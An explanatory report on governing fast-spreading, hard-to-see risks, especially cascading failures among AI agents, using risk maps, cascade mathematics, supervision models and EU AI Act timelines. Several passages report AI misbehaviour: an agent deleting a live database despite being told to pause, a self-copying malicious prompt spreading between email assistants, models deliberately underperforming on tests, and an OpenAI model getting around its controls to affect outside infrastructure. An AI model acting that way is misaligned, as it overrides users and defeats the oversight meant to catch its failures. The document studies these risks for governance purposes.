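# Governing risks that spread fast and are hard to see, including cascading AI failures

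## What makes a risk fast-moving and opaque

A risk is fast-moving if the failure can do its harm within minutes or hours, and opaque if people can hardly observe the failure until the harm has happened. Trading programs, electricity grids and widely shared software have all produced failures that were both. The newest source is the AI agent, an AI system that takes actions in other systems, often many in a row, without a person approving each one. Agents act at machine speed and increasingly hand work to one another, so one agent can build on another's mistake. A chain in which one failure causes others, and those cause more, is called a cascade.

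A risk's velocity is how quickly a failure spreads and does harm once it has begun. Its visibility is how well people can observe it before and while it causes harm, and a risk with little visibility is opaque. The response delay is the total time from the start of a failure to effective action, which includes noticing the failure, understanding it, deciding what to do and acting. The higher the velocity, the more harm is done during this delay. Poor visibility makes the delay longer, mostly because people take longer to notice and understand the failure. Whether a failure is fast therefore depends on who has to stop it, so one that takes six hours is slow for a staffed control room but very fast for a ministry.

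Managers and regulators disagree about the remedy. Some rely on prior review, which means examining and approving a system before it is released or changed. Others put more trust in automatic stops. These include circuit breakers, which automatically pause activity when it crosses a preset limit, and kill switches, which shut a system down completely, either by hand or automatically. A third group wants less tight coupling, the condition in which one part's failure reaches others at once, with no slack or buffer between them. Tight coupling is central to the sociologist Charles Perrow's theory of accidents. Others want faster detection and a shorter reporting window, the time the law gives a company to report an incident to an authority. Still others would focus on resilience, the ability to keep essential functions going during a failure and to recover afterwards.

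### A map with four boxes

In *AI's Impact on Risk Management*, Birud Sindhav, a marketing professor at the University of Nebraska at Omaha, plots the velocity of risks against their visibility. The article appeared in *Uncertainties and Risks*, the July 2026 issue of the Hitachi Research Institute's journal. Sindhav argues that fast, opaque risks existed before AI, when managers could treat them as exceptional, and that AI has made them common.

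| | Slow | Fast |
|---|---|---|
| **Visible** | Codified | Sprawling |
| **Opaque** | Silent | Cascading |

Codified risks are those that law and procedure already cover. Sindhav's example is *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, in which a Canadian tribunal held the airline liable for misleading advice from its chatbot. The chatbot had been in service for months, the bad advice was in plain text, and existing liability law could deal with the case.

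A silent risk is hard to notice because the system's output looks right. Unity Technologies, which makes software for building video games, lost a reported $110 million and 37 per cent of its market value in 2022 after its Audience Pinpointer algorithm drifted on weak incoming data. Drift is a model's gradual loss of accuracy as the world comes to differ from the data it learned from. According to Sindhav, the technology worked as designed, but the company had no way to check whether the design was still right.

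Sindhav's example of a sprawling risk is shadow AI, the AI tools that employees adopt without their employer's knowledge or approval. In a survey by the Purple Book Community and the security company ArmorCode, 86 per cent of security leaders claimed a complete inventory of the AI in their organisations, while 59 per cent said that unsanctioned AI was already present. These figures do not fit the label "visible" well, because a security chief who claims a full inventory but suspects that tools are missing from it can see that a problem exists, but not where it is. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a November report by Chinese and international contributors, gives a clearer example. Before Ireland's 2025 presidential election, a fabricated video circulated on social media, falsely announcing that the candidate Catherine Connolly had withdrawn. Anyone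 could see the video, and the platform removed it after receiving reports, but the difficulty was catching up with its spread.

Sindhav considers the cascading box the most important on the map and illustrates it with a company running thousands of agents in parallel. In a comparison with malware borrowed from the writer Andrew Burt, these agents act at many scattered points, follow hidden logic, and finish before a human reviewer could step in. Without logs and a kill switch, the company can neither undo an incident by hand nor fully explain it later. Sindhav also cites a public example, Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic withheld from general release in April 2026 after the model autonomously found and exploited a seventeen-year-old flaw in the FreeBSD operating system. The example fits poorly because, although the episode shows alarming hacking ability, Sindhav's account of it describes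 no failure passing from one system to the next. The evidence for this box is the weakest in the article, and the case for it rests mainly on reasoning about how agents work.

Sindhav argues that the slow half of the map calls for compliance and the fast half for design. Compliance means writing rules, checking that people follow them and correcting those who do not. It suits failures that can wait, as Air Canada's could wait for a tribunal. Design means building limits into a system before it runs, because nobody will have time to add them during a failure. This seems right for the fast half but too simple for the slow half. An auditor with a checklist would presumably have found that Unity's algorithm did what its specification required. Catching a silent risk takes someone who checks the system's results against what is happening in the world, which is closer to research than to compliance.

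### Four technologies compared

The two properties are older than AI, and a comparison across technologies shows what each does to the time available for action.

Asbestos was a slow and hidden risk. Its fibres cause mesothelioma, a cancer that typically appears at least 30 years after first exposure, according to the Health and Safety Executive's *Mesothelioma statistics for Great Britain, 2025* (2025). British industry used asbestos widely from 1950 to 1980. Annual mesothelioma deaths reached about 2,500 in the 2010s, some ten times the number in the early 1970s, and there were still 2,146 in 2024, according to *Mesothelioma statistics for Great Britain 2026* (2026). The authorities had decades to act, but most of that time was of little use to anyone watching for illness, because symptoms appear late. By the time the death figures showed the scale of the problem, the exposures that would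 cause the next thirty years of deaths had already happened.

Road crashes, by contrast, are a slow-moving and visible risk. Each crash is over in a moment, but it seldom sets off another far away, and the harm occurs at a steady rate that is easy to count. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) counts deaths every quarter. Its latest *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate* puts them at 36,640 in 2025 and 7,770 in the first quarter of 2026. NHTSA also estimates a 2025 rate of 1.10 deaths per 100 million vehicle miles, the second lowest since records began in 1975. The toll is large, but regulators have time to change a rule, wait a year, measure the result and change the rule again.

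With trading algorithms, the time to respond shrinks to minutes. In late July 2012, the American brokerage Knight Capital installed new trading software on seven of its servers but not the eighth. When the software went live on 1 August, a disused function on the eighth server started running again. The US Securities and Exchange Commission later found that the firm had sent millions of unintended orders into the market in about 45 minutes and lost more than $460 million. Knight's staff could see that something was badly wrong but did not know what was causing it, and they spent the time they had trying to find out.

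AI agents can act just as fast, and they can do far more kinds of things than place orders. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes how an error that would have stayed isolated in a lone agent spreads when agents work together. One agent produces a wrong output and passes it to a second, which accepts it as valid input and builds on it. Handoffs in ordinary language increase the risk because a mistake can take more forms in free text than in a structured format. Agents also tend to lose track of the overall objective, so errors often pass through the network unnoticed and unchecked. The paper also holds that more reliable individual agents would mean fewer cascades, so the position of agents on the map could change.

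People may have only the time between two of an agent's steps to intervene. The World Internet Conference cites a July 2025 case in which an agent on an online coding platform deleted a company's live database although the user had asked it to pause code changes. This agent caused the damage without a cascade of failures. Human monitoring is also a limited safeguard. Sindhav cites research on "AI brain fry", the fatigue that comes from supervising AI, which found that productivity fell and resignations rose among employees who had to monitor several agents at once.

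Experts take the danger from multi-agent AI systems seriously but disagree about what kind of danger it is. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, one participant feared agents that coordinate and exploit weaknesses "faster than humans can intervene". Another comment described multi-agent systems as "more a catalyst of other risks" than a risk of their own. These comments are judgements and do not measure how fast real agents have failed.

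### Earlier ways of sorting hazards

Researchers were classifying hazards by what people can observe, and when, long before software agents became a concern. The psychologist Paul Slovic gave the best-known account in *Perception of risk* (1987). Slovic and colleagues had asked people to rate dozens of hazards on many qualities, and the ratings clustered around two factors. The first was dread, which combined a feeling of no control, the potential for catastrophe and fatal consequences. The second was the unknown, which covered hazards that people judged to be unobservable, new, unfamiliar to science and delayed in their effects.

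This work concerned perception, and a hazard can feel unknown to the public even when specialists understand it well. Its second factor is still a clear precursor of visibility. In Slovic's ratings, hazards that people could not observe also had delayed effects, as with asbestos or a chemical that causes cancer years later. Sindhav's map separates these two traits, and its cascading box holds risks that people cannot observe but that take effect without delay.

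Klinke and Renn (2006), in *Systemic Risks as Challenge for Policy Making in Risk Governance*, worked with hazards themselves instead of opinions about them. They took over nine criteria from a German government advisory council. Beside the classic pair, extent of damage and probability, these include uncertainty, geographic spread, persistence, reversibility and a "delay effect", meaning a long latency between the first event and the damage. The council had grouped risks with extreme scores into six classes and named them after figures in Greek myth:

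- Damocles: enormous damage at low probability, as with nuclear plants and dams.
- Cyclops: damage that is fairly well known at a probability that is not, as with earthquakes.
- Pythia: both damage and probability uncertain, as with sudden shifts in the climate.
- Pandora: persistent, irreversible damage that people often discover only after its cause has spread everywhere.
- Cassandra: damage that is probable, large and well understood, but so delayed that nobody will acknowledge it. Gradual climate change is the example.
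- Medusa: public fear far above the experts' assessment, as with electromagnetic fields.

Klinke and Renn's classification deals with opacity throughout, but it treats time almost only as slowness. Delay counts as a danger sign because it tempts people to ignore the risk, and none of the nine criteria measures whether a failure moves faster than its managers can respond. The classification also leaves out car accidents because each does limited damage, however many victims they add up to. Still, the article partly anticipates the newer concern. It lists "ripple effects", secondary and tertiary consequences in other fields and countries, among the marks of a systemic risk. It also calls for production technologies that tolerate human error and leave enough time for counteraction, the same design discipline that Sindhav describes twenty years later.

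### Two kinds of speed

Writers on AI risk often use "fast" in two senses without distinguishing them. The first is how fast a technology changes. Technology tends to change faster than the law and institutions that govern it, which is known as the pacing problem. This gap leads to review debt, the unresolved questions about one generation of a system that its reviewers carry into the next. The second sense is velocity, or how fast a single failure spreads.

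How quickly a technology changes and how quickly it causes harm vary independently. Electricity grids change slowly, but a fault can black out a region within minutes. Some harms from generative AI, which changes quickly, build up over a school term. The World Internet Conference cites an experiment with nearly 1,000 high-school students, some of whom practised mathematics with an AI tutor that could give them the answers. Those students did better during practice, but once the researchers took the tutor away, they scored about 17 per cent lower in examinations than students who had never had one.

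Sindhav's map mixes the speed of adoption with the speed at which failures spread. It puts shadow AI in the fast half because employees adopt tools more quickly than their company can approve them, but nothing has yet failed when somebody opens an unapproved chatbot. Incident counts can also be mistaken for a measure of speed. The OECD's monitor of AI incidents and hazards, which collects media reports, held about 2,700 records for 2024, about 4,600 for 2025, and more than 4,600 for the first eight months of 2026. Even if press coverage tracked events perfectly, the rise would show that failures had become more common, not that individual failures spread faster.

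Confusing the two problems matters in practice because they need different solutions. A legislature that cut its drafting time from three years to three months would greatly reduce the pacing problem, but it would have done nothing to stop Knight Capital's 45-minute trading failure.

### Three sources of opacity

Opacity also has several causes, and the best known is that the system's inner workings are unreadable. A modern AI model computes its output from billions of numbers set during training. Engineers can inspect every one without learning why the model took a particular action. Sindhav, drawing on the OECD's AI principles, distinguishes traceability from explainability. A system is traceable if someone can reconstruct what it did from records of its inputs, decision points and outputs, and explainable if someone can state its reasoning in terms a human can evaluate. Good logs make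 a system traceable but may not make it any more explainable.

A system can also be opaque because nobody has mapped what depends on what, even if each part's owner understands that part. Any competent engineer could read Knight Capital's code, but the firm lacked an accurate picture of which code was running where. The same thing happens between companies. The Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, found in 2025 that generative AI depends on a small number of suppliers of specialised chips, cloud services and pretrained models. Banks that look independent may therefore go down together when a shared supplier does.

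The last source is information that somebody has but does not share. A company may know of a near miss caused by a flaw that its competitors' products also have, which the competitors will discover only when their own products fail. The World Internet Conference assessed 24 countries on their readiness to govern advanced AI and found that fewer than 30 per cent had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. When agents from several firms interact, each firm holds only its own part of the record. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) therefore holds that detecting and limiting failures that compound across agents will require system-wide measures that no single party can carry out alone.

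Reducing one source of opacity may not reduce the others. Better tools for interpreting AI models would not have helped Knight Capital, and a reporting law cannot make developers provide an explanation they do not have.

### What two axes leave out

Sindhav's map sorts risks by how they behave but leaves out their severity and reversibility. A burst of garbled automatic emails and a burst of wrong instructions to a hospital's drug pumps can both be fast and opaque, so they would occupy the same box, even though the pump errors could do patients serious, permanent harm and the emails may need only an apology. Klinke and Renn included reversibility among their criteria, and *Toward Resilient Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) lists it as part of a task's context, alongside the opacity and speed of the AI that performs the task.

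The World Internet Conference has a second map that supplies much of what is missing by sorting risks by urgency and potential consequences. Urgency combines the harm already occurring, the speed of its spread and the time left for effective intervention. Potential consequences cover the reach, duration and reversibility of the harm. Urgent but local harms call for quick containment. Long-term monitoring and early adjustment are the priority for wide effects that build up gradually. Urgent risks with wide and hard-to-reverse consequences call for tests of dangerous capabilities before deployment, with human takeover, rollback and shutdown kept available afterwards. Other risks can be left to routine management.

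This scheme rightly separates the emails from the drug pumps, but it leaves out visibility. Urgency depends partly on harm already occurring, and people can only count the harm they have noticed, so an opaque risk may look less urgent than it is. Neither map has numerical thresholds, so two sensible people could put the same system in different boxes. The World Internet Conference describes its placements as qualitative comparisons.

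A risk's classification can also change over time. The World Internet Conference expects dangers seen only in controlled tests to reach the real world as capabilities spread. One already did in 2026, when an OpenAI model got around its controls and affected real infrastructure connected with the AI platform Hugging Face. Integrating AI more deeply into critical systems can leave less time to intervene, while better safeguards can return a risk to routine management. Prolonged reliance on AI also erodes human capability, according to *Toward Resilient Human-AI Collaboration*. If so, staff who have stopped doing a job by hand may miss errors they would once have caught, even if the software hasn't changed.

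## Why slow review fails when failures spread quickly

Slow review copes badly with fast-spreading failures for four reasons. The most obvious is that a failure grows while people work out how to respond. A small change in a system can also turn failures that die out into failures that keep growing. Reviewers mostly examine individual parts, but cascades come from the way parts interact. Finally, the system often changes before the reviewers finish.

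### Delay multiplies harm

Suppose a company runs a very large number of AI agents, and at 3 a.m. one of them starts producing faulty instructions that other agents accept and pass on. The number of faulty agents doubles every 30 minutes. An engineer notices the problem at 6 a.m., and by 8 the team understands the cause. At 9.30 a manager agrees to shut the agents down, and by 10 they have stopped. The response delay is seven hours, and this formula gives the size of the failure at the end of it:

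size = starting size × 2^(delay ÷ doubling time)

Seven hours contain 14 half-hours, so the number of faulty agents doubles 14 times, from 1 to 16,384.

| Step | Time taken | Faulty agents at the end of the step |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing | 3 hours | 64 |
| Understanding | 2 hours | 1,024 |
| Deciding | 1.5 hours | 8,192 |
| Acting | 0.5 hours | 16,384 |

Noticing the fault takes longer than any other step, yet only 64 agents are faulty when it ends. The final half hour adds as many faulty agents as the previous six and a half hours combined. Still, saving 90 minutes at any step has the same effect, so the company need not concentrate on the last ones. The saving shortens the delay by about a fifth and cuts the number of faulty agents by seven-eighths. If the manager had approved a shutdown in advance, the decision would take no time, and the delay would fall to 5.5 hours and the number of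 faulty agents to 2,048. Noticing the fault at 4.30 instead of 6 would achieve the same, although a monitor sensitive enough to detect the first few faulty agents would also raise false alarms.

Slowing the spread can help even more. If the number of faulty agents doubled every 60 minutes, the same seven-hour delay would leave only 128 of them. To reach 128 by responding faster, the company would have to halve its delay to three and a half hours. Only the ratio of delay to doubling time matters, so engineers who slow a failure give everyone who has to respond to it more time.

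If a hazard doubles every year and a regulator takes 18 months to review it, the hazard will be about 2.8 times its original size by the time the regulator acts. That growth may be serious, but the regulator can foresee it and allow for it. An 18-month review is useless as a response to a failure that doubles every 30 minutes. It can help only beforehand, by making the first failure less likely or by limiting how far and how fast a failure could spread.

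The formula overestimates the spread once healthy agents start to run out. It can give 16,384 faulty agents at a company that has only 5,000. The spread slows as fewer healthy agents remain, and shutting the agents down after ten hours then leaves little more damage than doing so after nine. Some fast failures also cause harm without doubling. Knight Capital lost an average of about $10 million a minute because its software kept misfiring. In such a case, responding a fifth faster prevents roughly a fifth of the loss, much less than it would prevent in a cascade.

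### When failures die out and when they grow

Epidemiologists use the reproduction number, R, to describe whether a disease will spread, and it also applies to cascades. In a cascade, R is the average number of further failures that each failure directly causes.

If R is below 1, each round of failures is on average smaller than the one before, and the cascade dies out. One failure causes R others on average, those cause R² more, and so on. The expected total, including the first failure, is:

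1 + R + R² + R³ + … = 1 ÷ (1 − R)

That gives 2 failures when R is 0.5, 10 when it is 0.9 and 100 when it is 0.99. If R is above 1, the sum has no limit, and the cascade can grow until it runs out of targets. The closer R is to 1, the more a small increase adds to the expected total. Raising R from 0.5 to 0.6 adds half a failure, while raising it from 0.9 to 0.99 adds 90.

An ordinary upgrade can turn a system in which errors die out into one in which they can spread without limit. Suppose each agent sends its work to nine others, and each recipient has a 10 per cent chance of accepting an error and building on it. Then R, the average number of agents to which each affected agent passes the error, is 0.9. Adding two recipients per agent raises R to 1.1, even though no agent has become less reliable and the new connections are as safe as the old ones.

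Staff may not notice when R, the average number of further failures each failure causes, rises from 0.9 to 0.99. If each failure has many small, independent chances of causing another, the first failure causes no others in 41 per cent of cases when R is 0.9 and in 37 per cent when it is 0.99. The median cascade contains two failures in both cases. The average cascade is ten times larger at 0.99 because of rare, very large cascades, which may not happen for months. Even when R is 1.1, about 82 per cent of cascades die out by chance, so a company can cross the threshold of 1 and still have a run of minor incidents that makes its system look safe.

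Counting incidents is a slow way to tell an R of 0.9 from an R of 0.99. A hundred failures would directly cause about 90 others in the first case and 99 in the second, but chance alone typically moves such a count by nine or ten. The company would need records of several hundred failures, with a reliable account of which caused which, to distinguish them.

The speed of a cascade depends on both R, the average number of further failures each failure causes, and the time between one failure and the next. With an R of 2, a cascade takes months to become serious if each failure takes a month to cause others, but minutes if it takes a few seconds. Response delay therefore matters most when R is above 1 and the time between failures is short. R is also an average over parts of a system that may differ greatly. Network models of cascades avoid this simplification.

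It is unclear whether R is typically above or below 1 among AI agents. *When Should a Human Take Back Control?* (Yan, Roze and colleagues, 2026) describes conflicting findings. Jamshidi and colleagues found that false statements became weaker as they passed along chains of agents, although the agents also lost accurate information. Xie and colleagues tested six multi-agent frameworks and found that a single planted error could spread widely and leave the agents in lasting agreement on something false. The results may well depend on how the agents are connected, in which case no single value of R would describe them all.

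### A model of when to take back control

Yan and colleagues also offer a mathematical model of supervision in which incidents trigger further incidents. A person can either direct a single project with an AI's help or leave it to the AI alone. Human direction is more reliable but costs more. The person must decide when to take over, how closely to check the AI's work and when to hand the project back.

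The model uses a Hawkes process, a statistical description of events in which each event temporarily makes further events more likely, much as an earthquake is followed by aftershocks. In simplified form:

incident rate = baseline rate + the fading effects of all past incidents

There are two types of incident. In a state incident, the AI gets the facts of the project wrong. In an action incident, it attempts or reports something that it cannot do or isn't allowed to do. An incident of either type can raise the rate of further incidents of both types. One coding agent in the data tried to read a script from the wrong location, even though its earlier search had found the right one. It later reported that a setup step was missing from code it had already inspected, although the step was plainly there.

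Adding up an incident's fading effects over time gives R, the average number of incidents it directly causes. Yan and colleagues assume that checking weakens these effects but does not change the baseline rate. Checking that removed 40 per cent of the effect would reduce R from 1.5 to 0.9, so a supervisor could stop a cascade from growing without catching every error.

Yan and colleagues tested whether past incidents help predict later ones in two sets of agent records. The first contained 163 coding sessions, including 78 held back for testing. The second covered 950 agent runs on tasks with competing goals, with 270 failures among 9,017 decisions. In both, a model that included incident history predicted the test data better than an otherwise matched model without it. This evidence is modest because the coding test contained only 52 incidents and the labels were provisional. A hard task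 can also produce several errors in a row without one causing the next, and the controls for context may not have fully removed that effect.

In simulations, a policy that learned when to switch between human and AI control did better overall than leaving either in charge throughout. When the simulated project started under AI control, the policy put the human in charge 0.9 per cent of the time if incidents had half their usual tendency to trigger others, 46.4 per cent at the usual level and 73.6 per cent at one and a half times that level. Raising the fixed cost of human control from 25 per cent below its usual level to 25 per cent above cut the human's share of the time from 76.0 to 13.7 per cent. A company that follows such a policy will supervise its agents less when staff are expensive, even if the agents are no safer.

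The model's most important omission for fast, opaque failures is detection delay. Yan and colleagues assume that the supervisor learns of incidents in time to act, and they leave delayed detection for future work. They expect that a delay could let incidents build up before anyone took over, which might make steady supervision more valuable than waiting for a warning. In the overnight example, noticing the problem took three of the seven hours, so the simulated percentages are a poor guide to how much supervision such a company would need. The model also fixes the typical severity of incidents in advance, and the supervisor chooses only how likely a takeover is at each moment. Yan and colleagues say that critical incidents may need an immediate override, which they did not study.

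### The chance of failure and the chance of harm

A simpler model separates two things that reviewers often run together: how likely a system is to fail, and how likely a failure is to do harm. Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*, write it as:

expected loss = chance of failure × chance that a failure leads to harm × average severity of the harm

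The middle term depends on the system's level of automation, which ranges from 0 to 1. Srivastava and Sah score a system on how much it decides on its own, how hard it is for people to override, and how slowly people detect its failures. They use the highest of the three scores as the level of automation, on the principle that oversight is only as strong as its weakest point.

Srivastava and Sah give the example of a lender that uses AI to assess 1,000 applications a month. Three per cent of the decisions involve a failure, and each failure that isn't caught costs $50,000. With almost full automation, 85 per cent of the failures go through, and the expected loss is $1,275,000 a month. If human reviewers let only 15 per cent through, the loss falls to $225,000. Even if the reviewers cost $100,000 a month, the lender is $950,000 better off. The figures are invented, but they illustrate Srivastava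 and Sah's main argument that companies spend too much on making models accurate and too little on catching the mistakes that remain.

The equation assumes that harm occurs only when a system acts on a failure, and that the level of automation does not affect the chance of failure. Srivastava and Sah concede that the second assumption may not hold, because a highly automated company may test its software more or less than others do.

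Their application to Knight Capital is weaker. They take a loss of $440 million, assume that the firm could have lost at most about $500 million, set the chance that a failure does harm at 0.9 and work backwards to a 98 per cent chance of failure. One loss is not enough to estimate how likely it was beforehand, and a figure of 98 per cent would mean that nearly every comparable installation at Knight failed. They then estimate that better oversight, including a stop within five minutes, would have cut the expected loss to about $74 million. That result comes from assuming that only 15 per cent of failures would do harm, and the calculation does not use the five-minute limit. At Knight's average rate of loss, a stop after five minutes would have limited the loss to about $50 million.

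Srivastava and Sah's equation does not include time, so detection delay appears only as one of the automation scores. When they write of a failure "propagating", they mean that it gets past the controls and does harm, not that it starts a cascade. They recognise that an agent's failures may compound before anyone detects them, but the equation does not include this growth, and they have not tested the equation on real incidents. Separating the equation's terms is still useful. Testing an AI model before release mainly reduces the first term, while the second depends on how a company deploys the model, which a reviewer who sees only the model cannot judge.

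### Reviewing parts and missing connections

Reviewers need something definite to examine, such as a model, a medical device or a software update, but a cascade depends on what that thing is connected to. When the agents went from nine recipients each to eleven, errors could spread without limit, yet a reviewer who tested a single agent would have found no change in it.

The number of connections also grows faster than the number of agents. Ten agents that can all exchange messages form 45 pairs, 100 form 4,950 and 1,000 form 499,500. A thorough reviewer might test every agent but could hardly test every pair, and some failures occur only when three or more agents act in a particular order.

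Yan and colleagues cite Cohen, Bitton and Nassi, who showed in 2025 that a malicious prompt could copy itself from one AI email assistant to another. The prompt spread through the assistants' normal functions of reading messages and writing replies. Each assistant's output became another's input, so testing one assistant in isolation would not have shown the spread.

Even single models behave differently in use than in tests. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) call this the evaluation gap in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a research review guided by more than 100 experts. In one study they cite, language models that developers had adjusted to sound warm and empathetic were 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice. Yet these models scored similarly on standard tests to more reliable ones. In a medical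 setting, models with strong test scores still gave some unsafe or ambiguous answers across more than 300,000 real interactions. These studies concern models dealing with people, so they are only indirect evidence about how agents fail together.

Some models can also tell a test from real use, and Bengio and colleagues report that this has become more common. In experiments, some models have deliberately underperformed on tests. A model that shows a reviewer no dangerous behaviour may therefore behave differently once people rely on it.

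A shared supplier also connects systems that never exchange a message. Each organisation's reviewer could correctly approve its own application without learning that other organisations' applications depend on the same model and would fail if it failed. Buying from different suppliers may offer less protection than it appears to, since separately developed models seem to process information in similar ways, according to Bengio and colleagues.

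Reviewers can do better by testing whole systems, with many agents running together in a realistic environment. This would reveal some dangerous interactions, but only among the agents and tools that the testers thought to include. If a customer or supplier connects a new agent the following week, the system in use is no longer the one that was tested.

### Systems that change during review

The system may also change because its developer replaces the model inside it. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, tracks how fast models improve by measuring their time horizon, which is the length of task a model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. In January, METR (2026) estimated that this length had doubled about every 131 days (4.3 months) since 2023. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty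 and colleagues, 2026) estimated that it doubles about every 3.6 months.

At the November rate, an 18-month review would span five doublings. If the best models could handle one-hour tasks when it began, their successors could handle 32-hour tasks when it ended. This suggests how soon a reviewer's findings would go out of date, and any questions left open about the old model would add to the work of reviewing the new one. The rate is estimated largely from software tasks. A model that can handle tasks 32 times as long is not 32 times as dangerous, and the rate doesn't measure how quickly a failure would spread.

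Lawmakers face the same difficulty over longer periods, which is known as the pacing problem. Bengio and colleagues note that models improve significantly from month to month, while major laws usually take years to draft, negotiate and put into effect. International rules are no quicker to make. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) notes that negotiations take years and that countries' measures are not aligned.

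*Rethinking technology regulation in the age of AI risks* (Currie, Schlagwein and colleagues, 2025) gives three reasons why regulation lags. Regulators tend to act only after significant harm, they often lack the expertise to examine the systems, and a system's risk can change with its use. A customer-service chatbot that poses little danger may need strict oversight once people turn to it for mental-health advice. More staff would help fill the gap in expertise, but users could still find new purposes for a product after its approval.

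*The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag* (Liu, 2026) applies an idea close to response delay to governments. Liu asks how long the effects of AI-controlled robots take to become visible, how long institutions then take to respond, and how long support takes to reach the people affected. Liu counts a new enforceable duty or a formal regulatory review as a response, but not announcements or early consultations. Liu adds that a government can react quickly to everything it sees and still be far behind if companies report only a small share of their robots.

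The European Union's AI Act shows how long the process can take. The dates below come from European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 2021 | The European Commission proposes the law |
| 12 July 2024 | The EU publishes the final text |
| 2 February 2025 | The first bans on prohibited uses apply |
| 2 August 2025 | Rules for general-purpose AI models apply |
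| 2 August 2026 | Most of the remaining rules apply |
| 2 December 2026 | Bans added in 2026 apply |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties apply to high-risk systems in listed fields, such as employment (originally August 2026) |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties apply to high-risk AI in regulated products (originally August 2027) |

The last two dates reflect a postponement in the Digital Omnibus on AI, a law amending the act. The European Parliament's press release *AI Act* (2026) reports that Parliament approved the changes in mid-June, and EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that the Council gave final approval by the end of the month. For high-risk systems in the listed fields, the extra 16 months are long enough for more than four doublings at METR's November rate.

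Late technical standards were also part of the reason. Companies need these standards to explain how to meet the high-risk duties, and in May 2023 the Commission had asked Europe's standards bodies to deliver them by April 2025. The bodies missed that deadline and a second one in August 2025. The first standard, on quality management, appeared in October 2026, while the others were still in preparation. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the amendments were more cosmetic than real and mainly gave Brussels more time. Raposo objects that the act demands too much of high-risk systems, and an earlier start date would not have addressed that objection either.

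Lawmakers can move faster on a narrow question. The same amendments banned "nudifier" apps, which produce fake nude images of people, and the new bans began to apply less than six months after Parliament's vote. A ban on one kind of product is much easier to write than a set of duties for systems as different as recruitment software and medical devices.

The process also took so long that AI changed before the act was finished. The Commission proposed the act before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, and Parliament and the Council later added a chapter on general-purpose models. Bengio and colleagues describe a similar problem with rules that require stricter risk management for models trained with more than a set amount of computing power. Developers have since learned to improve models by using more computing power when the models answer questions, so a model can become more capable without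 crossing the training threshold.

Regulating earlier is also difficult, for a reason David Collingridge described in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) and now known as the Collingridge dilemma. While a technology is new, people can change it easily but do not know what harm it will do. By the time they know, businesses and households depend on it, and change is slow and expensive. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, in the *UCLA Law Review*, describes this as a tension between knowledge and control. Bengio and colleagues see the same tension in AI policy, where governments that act early may lock in ineffective rules and those that wait for firm evidence may leave people unprotected.

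Fast, opaque failures make the Collingridge dilemma worse. People often learn about a slower hazard while the harm is still fairly small, but a company whose AI agents fail overnight may discover the defect and suffer most of the damage on the same morning. Collingridge advised favoring decisions that are easy to correct if they prove mistaken. For agents, the correction also has to be quick, because even a cheap, simple repair comes too late if it takes a week to install.

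## The case for checking systems before release

Supporters of prior review argue that systems have to be checked before release because a reviewer can do little once a fast failure has begun. If the number of faulty agents doubles every few minutes, even a quick shutdown may come too late, and if the failure is also hard to see, nobody may know that a shutdown is needed. Testers have more time before release, when they can spend a week on a fault that would spread within minutes in a running system.

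Supporters also hold that development should go no faster than checking, because if release is the last dependable chance to act, a company that builds faster than it can check will miss it. Slower development gives people more time to find a flaw before it causes a failure, though it does not slow a failure already under way.

### The calls for a slower pace

Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, reported that the four biggest AI laboratories endorsed slower development within nine hours on 12 September 2026. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, made the fullest argument in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), giving two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had advanced much faster since the summer because it was increasingly helping to build its own successors, a process known as recursive self-improvement. The second was the OpenAI–Hugging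 Face incident, in which agents under test attacked outside systems. Amodei's personal forecast was that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm, just as badly behaved, could take over the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

Amodei thinks that a slowdown in 2023 would have made little sense, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. Today's models can, and an extra year or two of work on them could greatly reduce the risk. The plan has three steps:

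1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators lasting access like an employee's. They check its safety practices, report incidents and examine how it trains models as well as the finished models.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments seek an agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify it.

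Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else. According to *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026), Sam Altman then committed OpenAI to the same step. Elon Musk of xAI wrote "Dario is right", and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind approved of the direction but thought the details still needed work. The two firm commitments were to let outsiders look, and neither limited how fast the company would develop its models.

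That caution is reasonable because a laboratory that slows down alone may lose its place to a rival that doesn't, and may not make the world any safer. Amodei concedes that the perceived need to stay ahead of China limits how far democracies can slow down, and that some agreements between companies would need government support to be legal. Financial commitments also make it harder to slow down. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite an estimate that Anthropic alone signed computing agreements worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026, many of them lasting years.

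Supporters reply that some steps put a laboratory at little disadvantage even if its rivals do nothing, and that rivals have checked one another before. In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to let each other's inspectors onto their missile sites. The precedent is encouraging, but inspectors would find it harder to detect training runs than to count missiles.

Others in the industry support checking systems but not a slowdown. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, for the view that companies should get the engineering right and let independent evaluators question them, as financial auditors would. By 16 September, the industry was divided over a coordinated slowdown, according to ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026).

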